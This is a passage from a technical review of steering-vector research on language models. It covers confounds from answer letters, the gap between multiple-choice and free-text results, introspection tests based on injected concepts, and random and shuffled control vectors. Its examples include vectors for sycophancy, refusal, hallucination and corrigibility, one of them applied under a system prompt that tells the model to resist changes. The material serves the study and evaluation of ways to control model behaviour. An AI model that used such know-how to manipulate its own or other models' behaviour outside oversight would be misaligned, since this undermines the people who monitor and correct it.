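This contrast is partly built into the method. The subspace consists of the directions that move the letters, so a push outside it should hardly affect them. The 15.4% of the vector's squared norm that lies inside the subspace is more informative, because a random vector would have less than half a percent in so few dimensions. The vector's alignment with the letters must therefore come from the construction data. The letter effect also almost vanishes when Gao and colleagues read the activations before the options appear.

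### Where the meaning wins

The preference for letters also appears with Inference-Time Intervention (ITI), which adds vectors to selected attention heads instead of the residual stream. In the three models where an ITI-style method raised the intended answer under the original labels, the average letter effect after relabelling was between 6.26 and 7.34, while the average meaning effect was between −3.05 and 1.71.

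Results on other tasks are mixed. In MNLI, the model must decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Averaged over the models, the letter effect is larger under all five new assignments, but the meaning effect is positive in three of them and reaches 2.53. The results favour the letter for Llama, Mistral and Gemma under every new assignment, and the meaning for Qwen under every one. Accuracy before steering does not seem to explain this difference. Qwen was generally the most accurate model, but Gemma, for which the results favour the letter most strongly, was also fairly accurate, at 64% to 67%.

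On Social Chemistry 101, where the model judges whether an action is bad, ok or good, the meaning effect is larger under all five new assignments. The task may be easier to steer by meaning, but its pairs also contain different actions instead of one action in two contexts. Gao and colleagues also steered at earlier layers, such as layer 16 of 32 in Llama and Mistral, and the depth results suggest that the choice of layer could explain much of the reversal. Steering on Social Chemistry 101 at three-quarters depth would test this.

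### Balancing the letters during construction

One remedy is to vary the letters when building the vector. Gao and colleagues built one vector under each of the six assignments, averaged them and rescaled the result to the original length. In the 108-condition test, the identifier effect no longer exceeded the meaning effect in Llama and Gemma, and its lead in Mistral fell from 1.67 to 0.17. Under the original letters, the balanced vector gained 1.26, compared with 4.62 for the original vector. When the model had to answer with the label word itself, the balanced vector gained 3.91 and the original 2.85. A developer who compared them only on the original test would have chosen the original vector, which is worse for most purposes.

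The answer letter can still affect steering after balancing. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) randomised the answer letters when constructing each steering vector so that it would not simply encode "A" or "B". On many of their 40 datasets, steering still worked better when the desired answer had one letter rather than the other, and the favoured letter differed between datasets. Even if the letter cancels out of the vector, the model may respond to the vector differently depending on which letter it has to produce.

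The original CAA vectors keep their effect after relabelling for two behaviours, hallucination and refusal. When Gao and colleagues swapped A and B in the published questions for these behaviours, the steering effect was 0.94 to 1.10 times its original size. If the effect had come from the letters, it would have changed sign.

### From answer letters to free text

Users rarely ask a model to reply with a letter. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes that researchers still evaluate steering mostly with multiple-choice questions. Whether those results carry over to free text is a separate question from whether the vector favours a particular letter regardless of the answer it labels.

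Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs*, gave an early example of a mismatch between multiple-choice and open-ended answers. They applied the CAA corrigibility vector to Llama 2 7B Chat, with a system prompt instructing the model never to let users change it. When they asked whether it authorised a change to a more formal tone and listed two options, the steered model chose "Yes". When they removed the options, it replied that it could not change its tone without proper authorisation.

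These results come from one sampled reply to each version. Panickssery and colleagues print another reply to the same open question, apparently generated without the hostile system prompt, and in that reply the steered model does authorise the change. The contrast shows that the format can matter, but not how often it does.

Pres and colleagues also measured how several vectors changed the likelihood of fixed continuations to 50 open-ended prompts per dataset. For each prompt, GPT-4 wrote one continuation that showed the behaviour and one that did not. Among the examples where the unsteered model showed the weakest preference for the behaviour, the corrigibility vector slightly lowered the likelihood of corrigible continuations (by 0.01 on their normalised scale) and lowered that of non-corrigible ones by 0.04. ITI for truthfulness raised the likelihood of truthful continuations and lowered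 that of untruthful ones, by 0.08 each. Because the model scores text that GPT-4 wrote, this measures preference under teacher forcing, not what the model would write.

Gao and colleagues tested free generation more directly. They steered two Llama 2 Chat models with CAA vectors for hallucination, refusal and sycophancy, and collected 918 answers to open questions. Three language models scored each answer from 0 to 10, and the researchers used the median. On a sample of 180 answers, the median scores correlated at 0.93 with scores from human raters who did not know which answers came from steered models.

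| Effect of adding the vector | Multiple choice (log-likelihood) | Free text (points out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination, 7B | 2.82 | 0.29 |
| Hallucination, 13B | 3.81 | 2.72 |
| Refusal, 7B | 2.80 | −0.36 |
| Refusal, 13B | 3.76 | 0.10 |
| Sycophancy, 7B | −0.29 | 1.74 |
| Sycophancy, 13B | −0.66 | 0.49 |

The two columns use different scales, and the free-text tests used twice the steering strength, so only the general pattern is comparable. Of the six free-text effects, only hallucination in the larger model and sycophancy in the smaller one are clearly different from zero. The refusal vector therefore looks effective in multiple choice but changes little in free text. The sycophancy vector looks useless in multiple choice, although it does work in free text, at least in the smaller model.

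The original CAA paper already contained this pattern. In the 7B model, adding the refusal vector raised the probability of the refusing option from 0.74 to 0.89, but the free-text score stayed at 4.62 out of 10. Adding the sycophancy vector lowered the multiple-choice score from 0.69 to 0.62 but raised the free-text score from 0.58 to 1.26.

Newer models give partly similar results. Raj chose each vector's layer and strength using multiple-choice questions, then tested the same settings on 24 open prompts per behaviour in four models. The behaviour scores below run from 0 to 4.

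| Behaviour | Vector subtracted | No steering | Vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

Sycophancy steering again carries over to free text. Adding the refusal vector again fails to increase refusal, though subtracting it reduces refusal somewhat. Adding and subtracting the hallucination vector both raise the hallucination score slightly. Raj did not check the judge model against human ratings, so small differences deserve little weight. The judge's scores also leave out 12 of the 288 sets of three answers, because at least one answer in each was unfinished after 4,096 tokens, a kind of failure that a multiple-choice test cannot detect.

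The refusal vector passed the relabelling test. Its multiple-choice gain remained after A and B were swapped, so letter-following cannot explain why the vector failed in free text.

### Vectors that never used answer options

Relabelling requires labels to reassign, but many vectors come from ordinary text, where no letter stands for the target. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) points out that a free-form response also has no single token from which to read the behaviour. The paper tries reading it just before the response, at the last token of the response, and as an average over all the response's tokens. A vector built in any of these ways could still pick up something else, such as length or a stock opening phrase, and swapping answer letters would not reveal it.

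In *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) steered a 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model on questions about social bias and safety. They built vectors from the difference between the activations at the end of correct and wrong answers. The same vector gave a larger boost to whichever answer the model already preferred, even when that answer was wrong. It seems to have strengthened the model's existing preference instead of promoting correctness. To detect this, a tester has to report results separately for the questions that the unsteered model gets wrong.

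A vector can also shift a model's answers according to a label's meaning without improving the model's judgement. Gao and colleagues built a vector from prompts that contained only a label such as "expected", with no scenario or options. When the model had to answer with the label word, this vector moved the score by 2.62, nearly as much as the 2.85 from the vector built on thousands of scenarios. They also tested whether the scenario-based vector helped the models tell contexts apart, for example by rating the chef's cooking as more expected than the engineer's. Compared with random vectors, it lowered the share of correctly ordered pairs by 1.5 percentage points with the original answer letters, and it didn't improve the ordering in any of the other three answer formats.

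## Does the intervention supply an intermediate state or the final answer?

Relabelling can show whether a vector follows a letter or a meaning, but a vector that follows the meaning may still only push the model towards one answer. An intervention could instead change an intermediate value that the model then uses to work out the answer. Shih and colleagues built a task in which these two kinds of intervention give different results.

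### Changing one value partway through a calculation

The model reads a starting state and a list of moves, then writes the state after each move. There are eight possible states and two alternative sets of rules, called $D_8$ and $Q_8$ after the mathematical groups they come from. Under the $D_8$ rules, the states correspond to the positions of a square card with an arrow that shows through on both sides. Each move rotates the card a quarter turn in either direction or flips it over from left to right. The model sees arbitrary letters instead of a card.

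Counting the moves is enough to tell whether the card is face up and whether the arrow lies vertically or horizontally. The rest of the state is a single hidden bit, the direction the arrow points along that line, which depends on the order of the moves. If the arrow starts pointing up, a clockwise turn followed by a flip leaves it pointing left, while a flip followed by a clockwise turn leaves it pointing right.

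Shih and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to write out these states. In the test, they supplied the correct states up to some point, then edited the activation at the token for the current hidden bit without changing the token itself:

$$\tilde{z} = z + \Pi_U\big(\mu(\tilde{s}) - \mu(s)\big)$$

Here $z$ is the activation, $s$ is the current state, $\tilde{s}$ is the same state with the hidden bit reversed, and $\mu$ is a state's average activation over a separate set of examples. $\Pi_U$ restricts the change to 16 of the activation's 3,584 dimensions, chosen because they distinguish the two values of the bit.

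Suppose the arrow points up in the text, the edit changes the internal value to "down", and the next move is a clockwise turn. A model that continues from the text will write "right", and one that continues from the edited value will write "left". The next hidden bit followed the edited value 80% of the time under $Q_8$ and 91% under $D_8$, compared with about 2% for control edits of the same rank in other subspaces. The control rate is far below 50% because a model that ignores the edit writes the opposite bit.

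An edit that simply made the model write "left" would score equally well in this example. Shih and colleagues therefore kept the edited state and changed the next move. If the card turns anticlockwise instead, the arrow should end up pointing right, so an edit that simply made the model write "left" would give the wrong answer.

They also replaced the constructed edit with an activation copied from another run, in which the model was in the edited state but its next hidden bit was different. The prompt lists all the moves in advance, so the copied activation might already contain the other run's next state. A model that merely repeated that state would write the wrong bit.

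The table reports both controls as selectivity, the rate of the correct answer minus the rate of the competing one. A selectivity of 0 means the model wrote the two answers equally often.

| | Qwen, $Q_8$ | Qwen, $D_8$ | Mistral, $Q_8$ | Mistral, $D_8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next state follows the edited value | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Selectivity when the next move changes | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
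| Selectivity against the copied run's next state | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.89 |

These results are strong evidence that the edit supplies a state and the model then computes the answer from it. But the edit could instead be reversing whatever answer the model was going to write. That would pass both controls, because under both sets of rules, reversing the hidden bit before a move always reverses it afterwards. A task where changing the state does not always reverse the answer would rule this out.

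The result also depends on training. In the same test, Qwen models stayed at chance if Shih and colleagues had not fine-tuned them or had trained them only on final answers. Training a model to write each state seems to create an internal value that later computation uses. A model without this training may not have a similar value that a steering vector could change.

When the fine-tuned Qwen model wrote its own states, the edit still worked at a rate of 0.66 under $Q_8$ and 0.90 under $D_8$. This test covered only the runs that were correct up to the edit, 46% and 77% of the total. The final answer followed the edited state in 72% and 85% of these runs, but this is limited further evidence of the edit's effect, because once the model has written one changed state, the later ones may follow from the text.

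### Steering far beyond the natural range

Shih and colleagues then tested function vectors, a common type of steering vector made by averaging the outputs of selected attention heads over many examples of a task. A function vector for $Q_8$ produced the intended next state in 64% of held-out examples, compared with 80% for the direct edit, but at most 13% of its squared length lay in the 16 dimensions of that edit. The two interventions had similar effects on the output but changed the activations in mostly different ways, as the earlier argument about non-identifiability would suggest.

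Ordinary language tasks rarely have a hidden state with known rules, so the researchers tested a weaker claim on them. If a function vector works by recreating the activation the model has when it performs the task normally, then copying in that natural activation should work as well.

One task was translating English words into Spanish. A correct prompt contained ten examples, such as "dog → perro" and "cat → gato", followed by a new word. A shuffled prompt reassigned the translations, so "dog" might go with "gato". The researchers ran the model on the shuffled prompt and tried to restore the right answer by changing the final token's activation. They measured how far each change moved the model's preference from a wrong answer towards the right one.

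The reference intervention copied in the activations from the correct prompt at every remaining layer, which made the model prefer the right answer on all 64 test prompts. The table gives the other effects as fractions of the reference intervention's effect. The Qwen task was to change verbs from present to past tense.

| Change to the final token's activation | Qwen2.5-7B, past tense | Llama-3.1-8B, Spanish |
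|---|---|---|
| Natural activation, one layer | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Function vector, natural size | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Function vector, full size | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Natural change, enlarged | 0.612 | −0.101 |
| Average natural change, enlarged | 0.613 | 0.085 |
| Another task's function vector | 0.665 | −0.028 |
| Random direction | 0.175 | −0.316 |

The natural activation at one layer produced under 2% of the reference effect, and so did the function vector when scaled to the size of the natural change. The full-size vectors, 77 and 26 times as long as the typical natural change, produced 54% and 82%. So at the layer tested, successful steering did not recreate the activation that the model normally has when it does the task.

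The model still had to find the right word itself rather than get it from the vectors. The researchers built the vectors from 45 prompts that used different words from the test, so a vector couldn't have stored the translation of each test word. A general push towards Spanish words or past-tense verbs doesn't explain the gain either, because the competing wrong answer came from the same set of outputs.

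The last four rows of the table use directions the same length as the full-size function vector. In Llama, only the task's own vector clearly helped. In Qwen, a vector for a different task did slightly better than the past-tense vector, so Qwen's gain is poor evidence that the past-tense vector carries anything specific to past tense. Adding a large vector might, for example, make the model rely less on the misleading examples, although the study does not test this.

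In another test, Shih and colleagues assigned the right answer to one of two arbitrary labels, then switched which label it had. Without steering, Qwen followed the assignment on 93% of pairs and Llama on 70%. The steering effect did not switch with the labels, and part of it stayed with the same label, much as Gao and colleagues found with answer letters.

All the effects in the table come from one task and one layer in each model, which the researchers chose because steering worked well there. The difference between Llama and Qwen may therefore come from the task, layer or steering strength rather than the model. Copying one activation at the final token also leaves the rest of the shuffled prompt in place, so the experiment doesn't rule out a natural task state spread over several layers or positions.

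### Reading activations before or after the answer

If steering vectors worked mainly by storing target text, the best place to collect them would be text that already contains the target. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (Ye, Ran and colleagues, 2026) tested this prediction with 20 targets, such as mentioning cats, sounding happy, using many emoji and refusing to answer.

They built each vector from 16 source texts and steered three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. The test questions, such as "What supports creativity?", did not mention the target. A reply counted as a success only if a judge model rated it as both expressing the target and readable, so a reply of "cat cat cat" failed. The table shows the average success rate for each source text when they read the activation at the last token and when they averaged it over all tokens.

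| Source text | Last token | Average over tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction and question | 0.476 | 0.333 |
| Instruction, question and answer | 0.248 | 0.426 |
| Answer only | 0.216 | 0.198 |

Averaging over answers that already contain the target gave the lowest rate, 0.198, while reading the last token before an answer gave the highest, 0.476. Ye and colleagues conclude that good steering vectors capture what the model is about to do. They report each vector's score at its best layer and strength, but the advantage remained when they chose these settings on separate questions.

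The 0.476 and 0.198 results differ in text, position and whether there is an instruction. In a cleaner comparison, which keeps the instruction and reads the last token both times, adding an answer lowers the rate from 0.476 to 0.248. With averaged activations, however, adding an answer raises the rate from 0.333 to 0.426, so text that contains the target is not always a worse source.

These results are evidence against the idea that steering mainly replays stored text, but not against leakage in general, because the prompt still names the target. The emoji prompt tells the model to "answer every question in an emoji-heavy style". For the target "dog", the most effective kind of source contains an instruction to write about dogs and three example answers that mention them, and ends just before the word would appear again.

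Another experiment by Ye and colleagues suggests that this information accounts for much of the effect. They took the activation from a prompt with the instruction and examples, then subtracted the activation from the same final question and unfinished answer without them. The result is the change in activation made by asking for the target. Using the average of these differences instead of ordinary contrastive vectors raised the success rate from 0.601 to 0.863 in Gemma, from 0.348 to 0.546 in Llama and from 0.584 to 0.725 in Qwen.

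Their relation tasks provide better evidence that the vector does not store the answer. One source for the antonym vector consists of an instruction to reply with the antonym, followed by the word "big". It names the relation but contains no antonym. Across 16 such tasks, vectors from sources that stopped before the answer worked much better than vectors from completed pairs such as "big" and "small".

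The test used all the available word pairs, apparently including some that were used to build the vectors. With only 16 source prompts and up to 108 pairs per task, this overlap is unlikely to explain the whole advantage. It seems that the vectors specify the task and the model finds the word.

### Asking a model to name an injected concept

Supplying the target is harmless when the goal is to make a model talk about bread, but it is a problem when researchers inject a vector for "bread" to test whether the model can report its own internal states. If the model says "bread" when asked what it is thinking about, the vector may have produced the word directly.

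*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026), an Anthropic study first released in October 2025, uses the word "love" to explain the problem. A model begins its reply with "I am thinking about", as the question invites it to, and the injection then makes "love" more likely as the next word. The model could produce the word without first recognising anything about its own state.

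Lindsey told the model that a researcher might inject a thought and asked whether it detected one and, if so, what it was about. Lindsey made a vector for each of 50 words by recording the model's activation just before it replied to a request such as "Tell me about bread" and subtracting the average activation for other words. A reply counted as a success if it was coherent and the model reported an injected thought before mentioning the concept and identified the concept correctly.

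This order matters because a model could otherwise infer the injection from an odd word in its own output. In one reply that fails the test, the model denies detecting anything, writes "amphitheaters" in the middle of an unrelated sentence, and only then reports an injected thought.

Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the production Claude models reported one. Injecting the same vectors did not make Opus 4.1 answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions whose correct answer was "no".

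The rule keeps the model from using its own earlier words as a clue, but the vector can still supply the concept's name. Lindsey acknowledges this, writing that it is not surprising that the model talks about the concept once it has noticed an injection. The "yes" in the reply is more informative because it is not part of the meaning of a vector for "bread".

### Whether the name adds evidence

Later studies separate detection from naming. Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, measured naming alone by starting the model's reply with a statement that it had detected a thought and letting it fill in the concept. They found that detection and naming in Gemma 3 27B rely on largely different mechanisms, with naming in later layers. They also tried a prompt that rewarded detection but penalised the mention of any concept. The model still detected some injections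 and gave no false alarms, so a tendency to say the injected word doesn't fully explain its reports of detection.

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, go further and argue that correct names come only from steering. They injected 821 concepts into two open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. When Qwen reported an injection but named the wrong concept, it said "apple" 74.8% of the time. If it had partial access to the injected concept, its mistakes should have been related to that concept.

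They also stopped the injection at the end of the prompt, before Qwen began its reply. The detection rate hardly changed, but for injections at layer 50 or later, the model mentioned the right concept much less often. Wrong guesses appeared about 12 words into the reply, while correct names came after 15 to 43 words on average, depending on the layer. These results are consistent with continued steering gradually pushing the model towards the word.

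The evidence is only suggestive. For injections at layers 20 to 40, stopping the injection early made no significant difference to naming. A model with weak access to the concept might also guess a common word like "apple".

Stopping the injection does not remove all the target information, because the model can still draw on stored activations from the prompt. In *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026), the model writes nothing while steering is active. Lederman and Mahowald report that the stored activations in that study still helped the model pick the injected concept from a list. They argue that steering can have a lasting effect without the model recognizing that it was steered.

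A more direct approach is to measure how often the same injection produces the concept's name when nobody asks about injected thoughts. Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026) did this in *Did I See It or Think It?* with six models that accept images and text. They showed each model a blank grey image, injected one of 150 concepts, and asked what it saw, whether it detected an injected thought and what the thought was. For the baseline, they kept the injection but asked only for the main object and the first word that came to mind.

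| Exact concept named (%) | Asked about injected thoughts | First word that comes to mind |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 31.3 | 3.3 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 6.0 | 10.7 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.7 | 21.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 3.3 | 8.7 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 0.7 | 2.0 |

For the left column, the model must also report an injection and must not list the concept as visible in the image. The sixth model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, did not follow the baseline prompt. In four of the other five models, the injection produced the concept's name more often when the question did not mention injected thoughts, so correct names from those four are not evidence of introspection.

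Gemma is an exception, and simple steering towards the word does not explain its result. The comparison still favours introspection somewhat, because the researchers chose each model's layer and strength to maximise the score in the left column. Asking about injected thoughts also prompts the model to name something out of place, while asking for the first word that comes to mind may produce a habitual answer. The baseline would be more convincing if the researchers chose its layer and strength separately and tried several wordings.

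### What a "yes" shows

The "yes" can have the same kind of problem, because an injection can make a model more inclined to agree with anything. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) reports that this happens in small models. It compares the question about injected thoughts with questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. The injection raised the score for "yes" just as much on these questions, which accounts for the whole apparent effect.

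This doesn't hold for every model. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues found that injections never changed Gemma's correct "no" to "yes" on 100 factual questions. But plain factual questions may be too easy a control. Lederman and Mahowald asked Qwen3-235B whether it felt as though it had hands, using a setting at which it seemed good at detecting injections, and it said yes 29% of the time. It reported injected thoughts more often than that, so a tendency to say yes explains only part of the result.

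Even a model with no bias towards "yes" might be detecting something more general than an injection. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, added trials with no injection in which the prompt stated that the model was obsessed with some concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B had rarely reported an injection in ordinary control trials, but they often reported one in these trials. When the researchers added an answer option for manipulation through the text, Llama performed near chance and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. The models may therefore detect something unusual without identifying its source.

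Researchers can also avoid supplying the answer by asking about something the concept vector does not contain. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) injects a concept at one of ten positions in the prompt and asks the model which position it was. A vector for "bread" may make the model say "bread", but it contains no information about where it was added. Three models of 4 to 12 billion parameters all did better than the 10% expected from guessing, even when the position labels were shuffled. Accuracy was low when the concept word itself was placed at the position without an injection. The models must therefore have used some internal trace of the injection, although they could have done so by finding the most unusual position, without recognising it as an injected thought.

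## Comparing with random, shuffled and competing directions

Adding any large vector to a model's activations changes its output, so a gain after steering may not come from the direction the researcher chose. To help estimate how much of the gain would have appeared anyway, the researcher repeats the test with a comparison vector of similar strength, scores the output in the same way, and subtracts the second gain from the first. A random vector contains no information about the target, so a gain that clearly exceeds what random vectors produce must depend on the steering vector's direction.

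Random vectors can have effects too. *Many Are My Names* (2026) compared them with features from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into more interpretable directions. Depending on the layer, 69% to 85% of the random vectors had no clear, consistent effect, versus 21% to 26% of the features. But some random vectors consistently produced a theme, such as "burdens".

In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a random vector lowered the rate of "social" events by 6.6 percentage points. Compared with that vector, steering towards such events raised the rate by 23.7 points and steering away lowered it by 17.8. Compared with no steering, the rise was 17.1 points and the fall was 24.4, so which of the two effects looks stronger depends on the baseline. The paper used only one random vector and acknowledges that this is a limited control.

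### Equal length or equal disturbance

Vectors of equal length can disturb a model very unequally, so matching their lengths, the simplest way to make two vectors comparable, may not be enough. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, moved the model's activations the same distance in different directions. Uniformly random directions changed the next-token predictions less than random directions that matched the natural spread of the activations. A steering vector comes from real activations, so it may have a larger effect than a uniformly random vector of the same length, whatever it represents.

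Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *STEERCHECK*, therefore match vectors by KL divergence, here as a measure of dose rather than of harm. They run the model on neutral prompts that have nothing to do with the behaviour, and adjust each vector's strength $c$ until the output distribution has moved by about 0.1 over 16 tokens. For small changes,

$$\kappa \approx \tfrac{1}{2}c^2\, v^\top F v, \qquad \Delta s \approx c\, v^\top \nabla s = \sqrt{2\kappa}\;\frac{v^\top \nabla s}{\sqrt{v^\top F v}}$$

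Here $\kappa$ is the KL divergence, $v$ the vector, $s$ the behaviour score and $\nabla s$ its gradient. $F$ is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sensitive the output distribution is to a small push in each direction. Solving the first equation for the strength $c$ and substituting gives the last expression. A vector with four times the $v^\top F v$ of another gets half the strength. With $\kappa$ fixed, a vector can do better only by changing the behaviour more for the same overall change in the output distribution.

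This procedure sets the strength without using the behaviour scores, so it also avoids tuning on the test questions. However, it matches the vectors only for the chosen neutral prompts and the first 16 tokens, and they may disturb other text unequally.

### 960 comparison vectors

Luo and colleagues tested a CAA vector meant to make Qwen3-14B less sycophantic. On 128 items, it raised the preferred answer's logit relative to the other answer's by 4.23 on average. They compared it with 320 vectors from each of three families, all matched by KL divergence:

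- random vectors, drawn uniformly from all directions
- subspace vectors, which are random mixtures of the eight directions in which the activations vary most
- shuffled vectors, which they built from the same contrastive pairs after tossing a coin for each pair to decide whether to reverse its difference.

They later regenerated all 960 vectors from the saved random seeds and measured the cosine of each with the steering vector.

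| Family | Effect at the 95th percentile | Vectors that beat CAA | Adjusted p-value | Standard deviation of cosine | Cosine of 0.5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | 0.009 | 0.014 | 0% |
| Subspace | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | 0.009 | 0.338 | 7.8% |
| Shuffled | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | 0.016 | 0.577 | 25.3% |

The steering vector's average effect met the required p-value of below 0.01 against the first two families but not against the shuffled one. The four shuffled vectors that outperformed the steering vector all pointed in nearly the same direction as it, with cosines between 0.80 and 0.93.

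### Why shuffled vectors still point at the target

The random vectors are almost perpendicular to the steering vector because the model's activations have 5,120 dimensions. The cosine between random directions in that many dimensions has a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{5120} \approx 0.014$, which is what Luo and colleagues measured.

Picturing each pair's difference as an arrow on a map helps show why shuffling works differently. Every arrow goes 3 cm east, representing the behaviour, and 4 cm north or south, representing things that vary from pair to pair. Averaging many arrows cancels the north and south parts and leaves a steering vector that points east.

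The tester now tosses a coin for each arrow to decide whether to reverse it. The eastward parts mostly cancel, but rarely completely, because coin tosses seldom split evenly. This leaves a short arrow that points partly east or west and partly north or south. The tester then stretches it until it disturbs the model as much as the steering vector does. In this example, about 29% of the arrows made this way have a cosine above 0.5 with east.

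The general formula follows the same steps. Let $d_i$ be the difference for pair $i$, $n$ the number of pairs and $u$ the direction of the steering vector. The part of a shuffled average along $u$ has a standard deviation of $\mathrm{rms}(d_i^\top u)/\sqrt{n}$, where rms is the root mean square over the pairs. The whole shuffled vector has a length of about $\mathrm{rms}(\|d_i\|)/\sqrt{n}$. Dividing one by the other cancels $\sqrt{n}$:

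$$\mathrm{sd}(\cos) \approx A = \frac{\mathrm{rms}_i(d_i^\top u)}{\mathrm{rms}_i(\|d_i\|)}$$

In the map example $A = 3/5$, and in the tested Qwen layer it is 0.606, close to the measured 0.577. $A$ does not depend on $n$, so collecting more pairs does not solve the problem. Luo and colleagues simulated shuffled vectors for 21 combinations of model, behaviour and layer, all from two related Qwen series, and found standard deviations between 0.44 and 0.92.

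If all the arrows pointed exactly east, $A$ would be 1 and every shuffled vector would point exactly east or west. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* found that steering works best when the training differences agree in direction. The datasets that produce the best steering vectors therefore also tend to produce the shuffled controls with the largest target component.

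This probably explains an odd pattern in Raj's controls. At 109 combinations of model, behaviour, layer and strength, Raj compared CAA with 20 vectors from each of three families: random vectors of equal length, random vectors with equal KL divergence, and shuffled vectors. All three families had average gains below 0.004, against 0.124 for CAA. CAA beat the 97.5th percentile of the equal-length vectors at 96% of the settings and of the equal-KL vectors at 84%, but of the shuffled vectors at only 72%. Shuffled vectors point towards the target about as often as away from it, so their average effect is near zero even when some of them work almost as well as the CAA vector.

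### A valid test can still separate poorly

The shuffled comparison is still valid despite the overlap, and Luo and colleagues did not change their original verdict because of it. The test assumes that, if the labels meant nothing, either member of each pair could equally well have been the positive one. The real vector would then be just another shuffled vector, and it would rank in the top 1% about 1% of the time, however similar the vectors are.

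The overlap limits what the test can detect. If every pair agreed perfectly, about half the shuffled vectors would be copies of the steering vector, and even a vector that worked perfectly could not pass. Failing is therefore weak evidence that the labels don't matter, though passing is still good evidence that they do. Luo and colleagues recommend publishing $A$ and the cosines with the p-value, since computing them doesn't require running the model again.

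Their 960 vectors also show how slowly the effect falls as a vector turns away from the steering vector:

| Average cosine with the steering vector | −0.88 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.69 | 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect, as % of the steering vector's | −80 | 29 | 54 | 73 | 85 | 91 | 97 |

A vector with a cosine of 0.30 to the steering vector has only 9% of its squared length along that direction, yet such vectors had 73% of the steering vector's effect. Beating random vectors therefore doesn't show that the steering vector is the one direction that represents the behaviour. The table's three families of vectors differ in more than their cosines, and it covers only one behaviour and one layer of one model.

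The random family had an average effect of 1.12, about a quarter of the steering vector's 4.23. General disturbance seems to contribute less to the steering vector's effect than to an average random vector's, so subtracting 1.12 to correct for it would probably remove too much. If disturbance contributed 1.12 and the rest changed sign with the vector, reversing the vector should give an effect of about −2.0, but the measured effect was −3.90.

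### What a shuffled control can catch

*What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) gives an example where a random control alone would have been misleading. Eftekharizadeh added a sentence to each question saying that an expert chose a particular wrong option. This made Llama-3.2-3B 64 percentage points more likely to choose that option, although its explanations almost never mentioned the expert. Eftekharizadeh then found a direction that encodes which option the expert named, erased it from the activations, and measured how the start of the explanation changed.

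The effect was 0.28% as large as that of naming a different option, but clearly larger than the effect of random directions that matched the spread of the activations. Directions fitted in the same way to scrambled option labels reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect. If these directions kept part of the real direction, as the shuffled vectors in Qwen did, the fitting procedure accounts for less of the effect than those percentages suggest.

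Matching by length is especially unreliable when the intervention erases a direction. Erasing a direction $v$ removes only the part of the activation $h$ that lies along it, and the size of that part, $|\langle h, v\rangle|$, can differ greatly between vectors of equal length. The scrambled directions removed about as much as the real one, while the random ones removed 1.9 times as much. In Llama-3.2-1B, Eftekharizadeh replaced the component along the direction instead of erasing it, and the real direction beat both controls. But the edit along the real direction also changed the activations about three times as much as edits along the scrambled directions and twelve times as much as edits along the random ones, so the size of the edit could explain the result.

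### Mixed verdicts and a positive control

Luo and colleagues had set a stricter criterion in advance. A vector had to beat all three families on both its average effect and its effect on the items where it did worst. The sycophancy vector failed the second requirement against every family, as the seventh-smallest of its 128 effects was −1.50. Because nobody had measured how often a good vector would pass this part of the test, they treat the result as a failure to establish specificity, not as evidence that the vector is unspecific.

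A vector that makes a model continue English text in French was built to check that a vector could meet the full criterion. It did so in both Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. A vector for reducing toxic language passed in DeepSeek but not in Qwen. None of these three passes held when the analysis allowed a small departure from the assumption that the labels are interchangeable.

These tests shuffled differently, reversing exactly eight pairs in every block of 16. In the map example, the eastward parts would then cancel completely. These balanced shuffles contain less of the target when the pairs agree, so they should be easier to beat than the coin-toss shuffles in the sycophancy test. They also can't include the real labelling, which reverses no pairs, so the argument that the real vector is just one more draw no longer strictly applies. The French vector shows that a vector can meet the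 criterion with balanced shuffles, but not that a good vector would have passed the original test.

The sycophancy result also transferred poorly. Luo and colleagues built new vectors from a set of factual claims and tested them on 1,024 further items. In Qwen, the answer score rose by 0.37 with the vector and fell by 0.90 when they reversed it. DeepSeek showed no such transfer, and in Gemma-3-27B the score moved slightly the wrong way. Accuracy did not reliably improve in any of the three models.

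They then used 64 other facts to test what the Qwen and DeepSeek vectors encoded. Each fact had two versions of the prompt, one in which the user was wrong about it and one in which the user was right. Both vectors raised the score for correcting a wrong user under both scoring methods. In three of the four combinations of vector and scoring method, they also lowered the score for the correct answer when the user was right, which suggests that the vectors made the models contradict users whether or not they were right. This may come from the data used to construct the vectors, in which the preferred answer always began with "No" and the other with "Yes".

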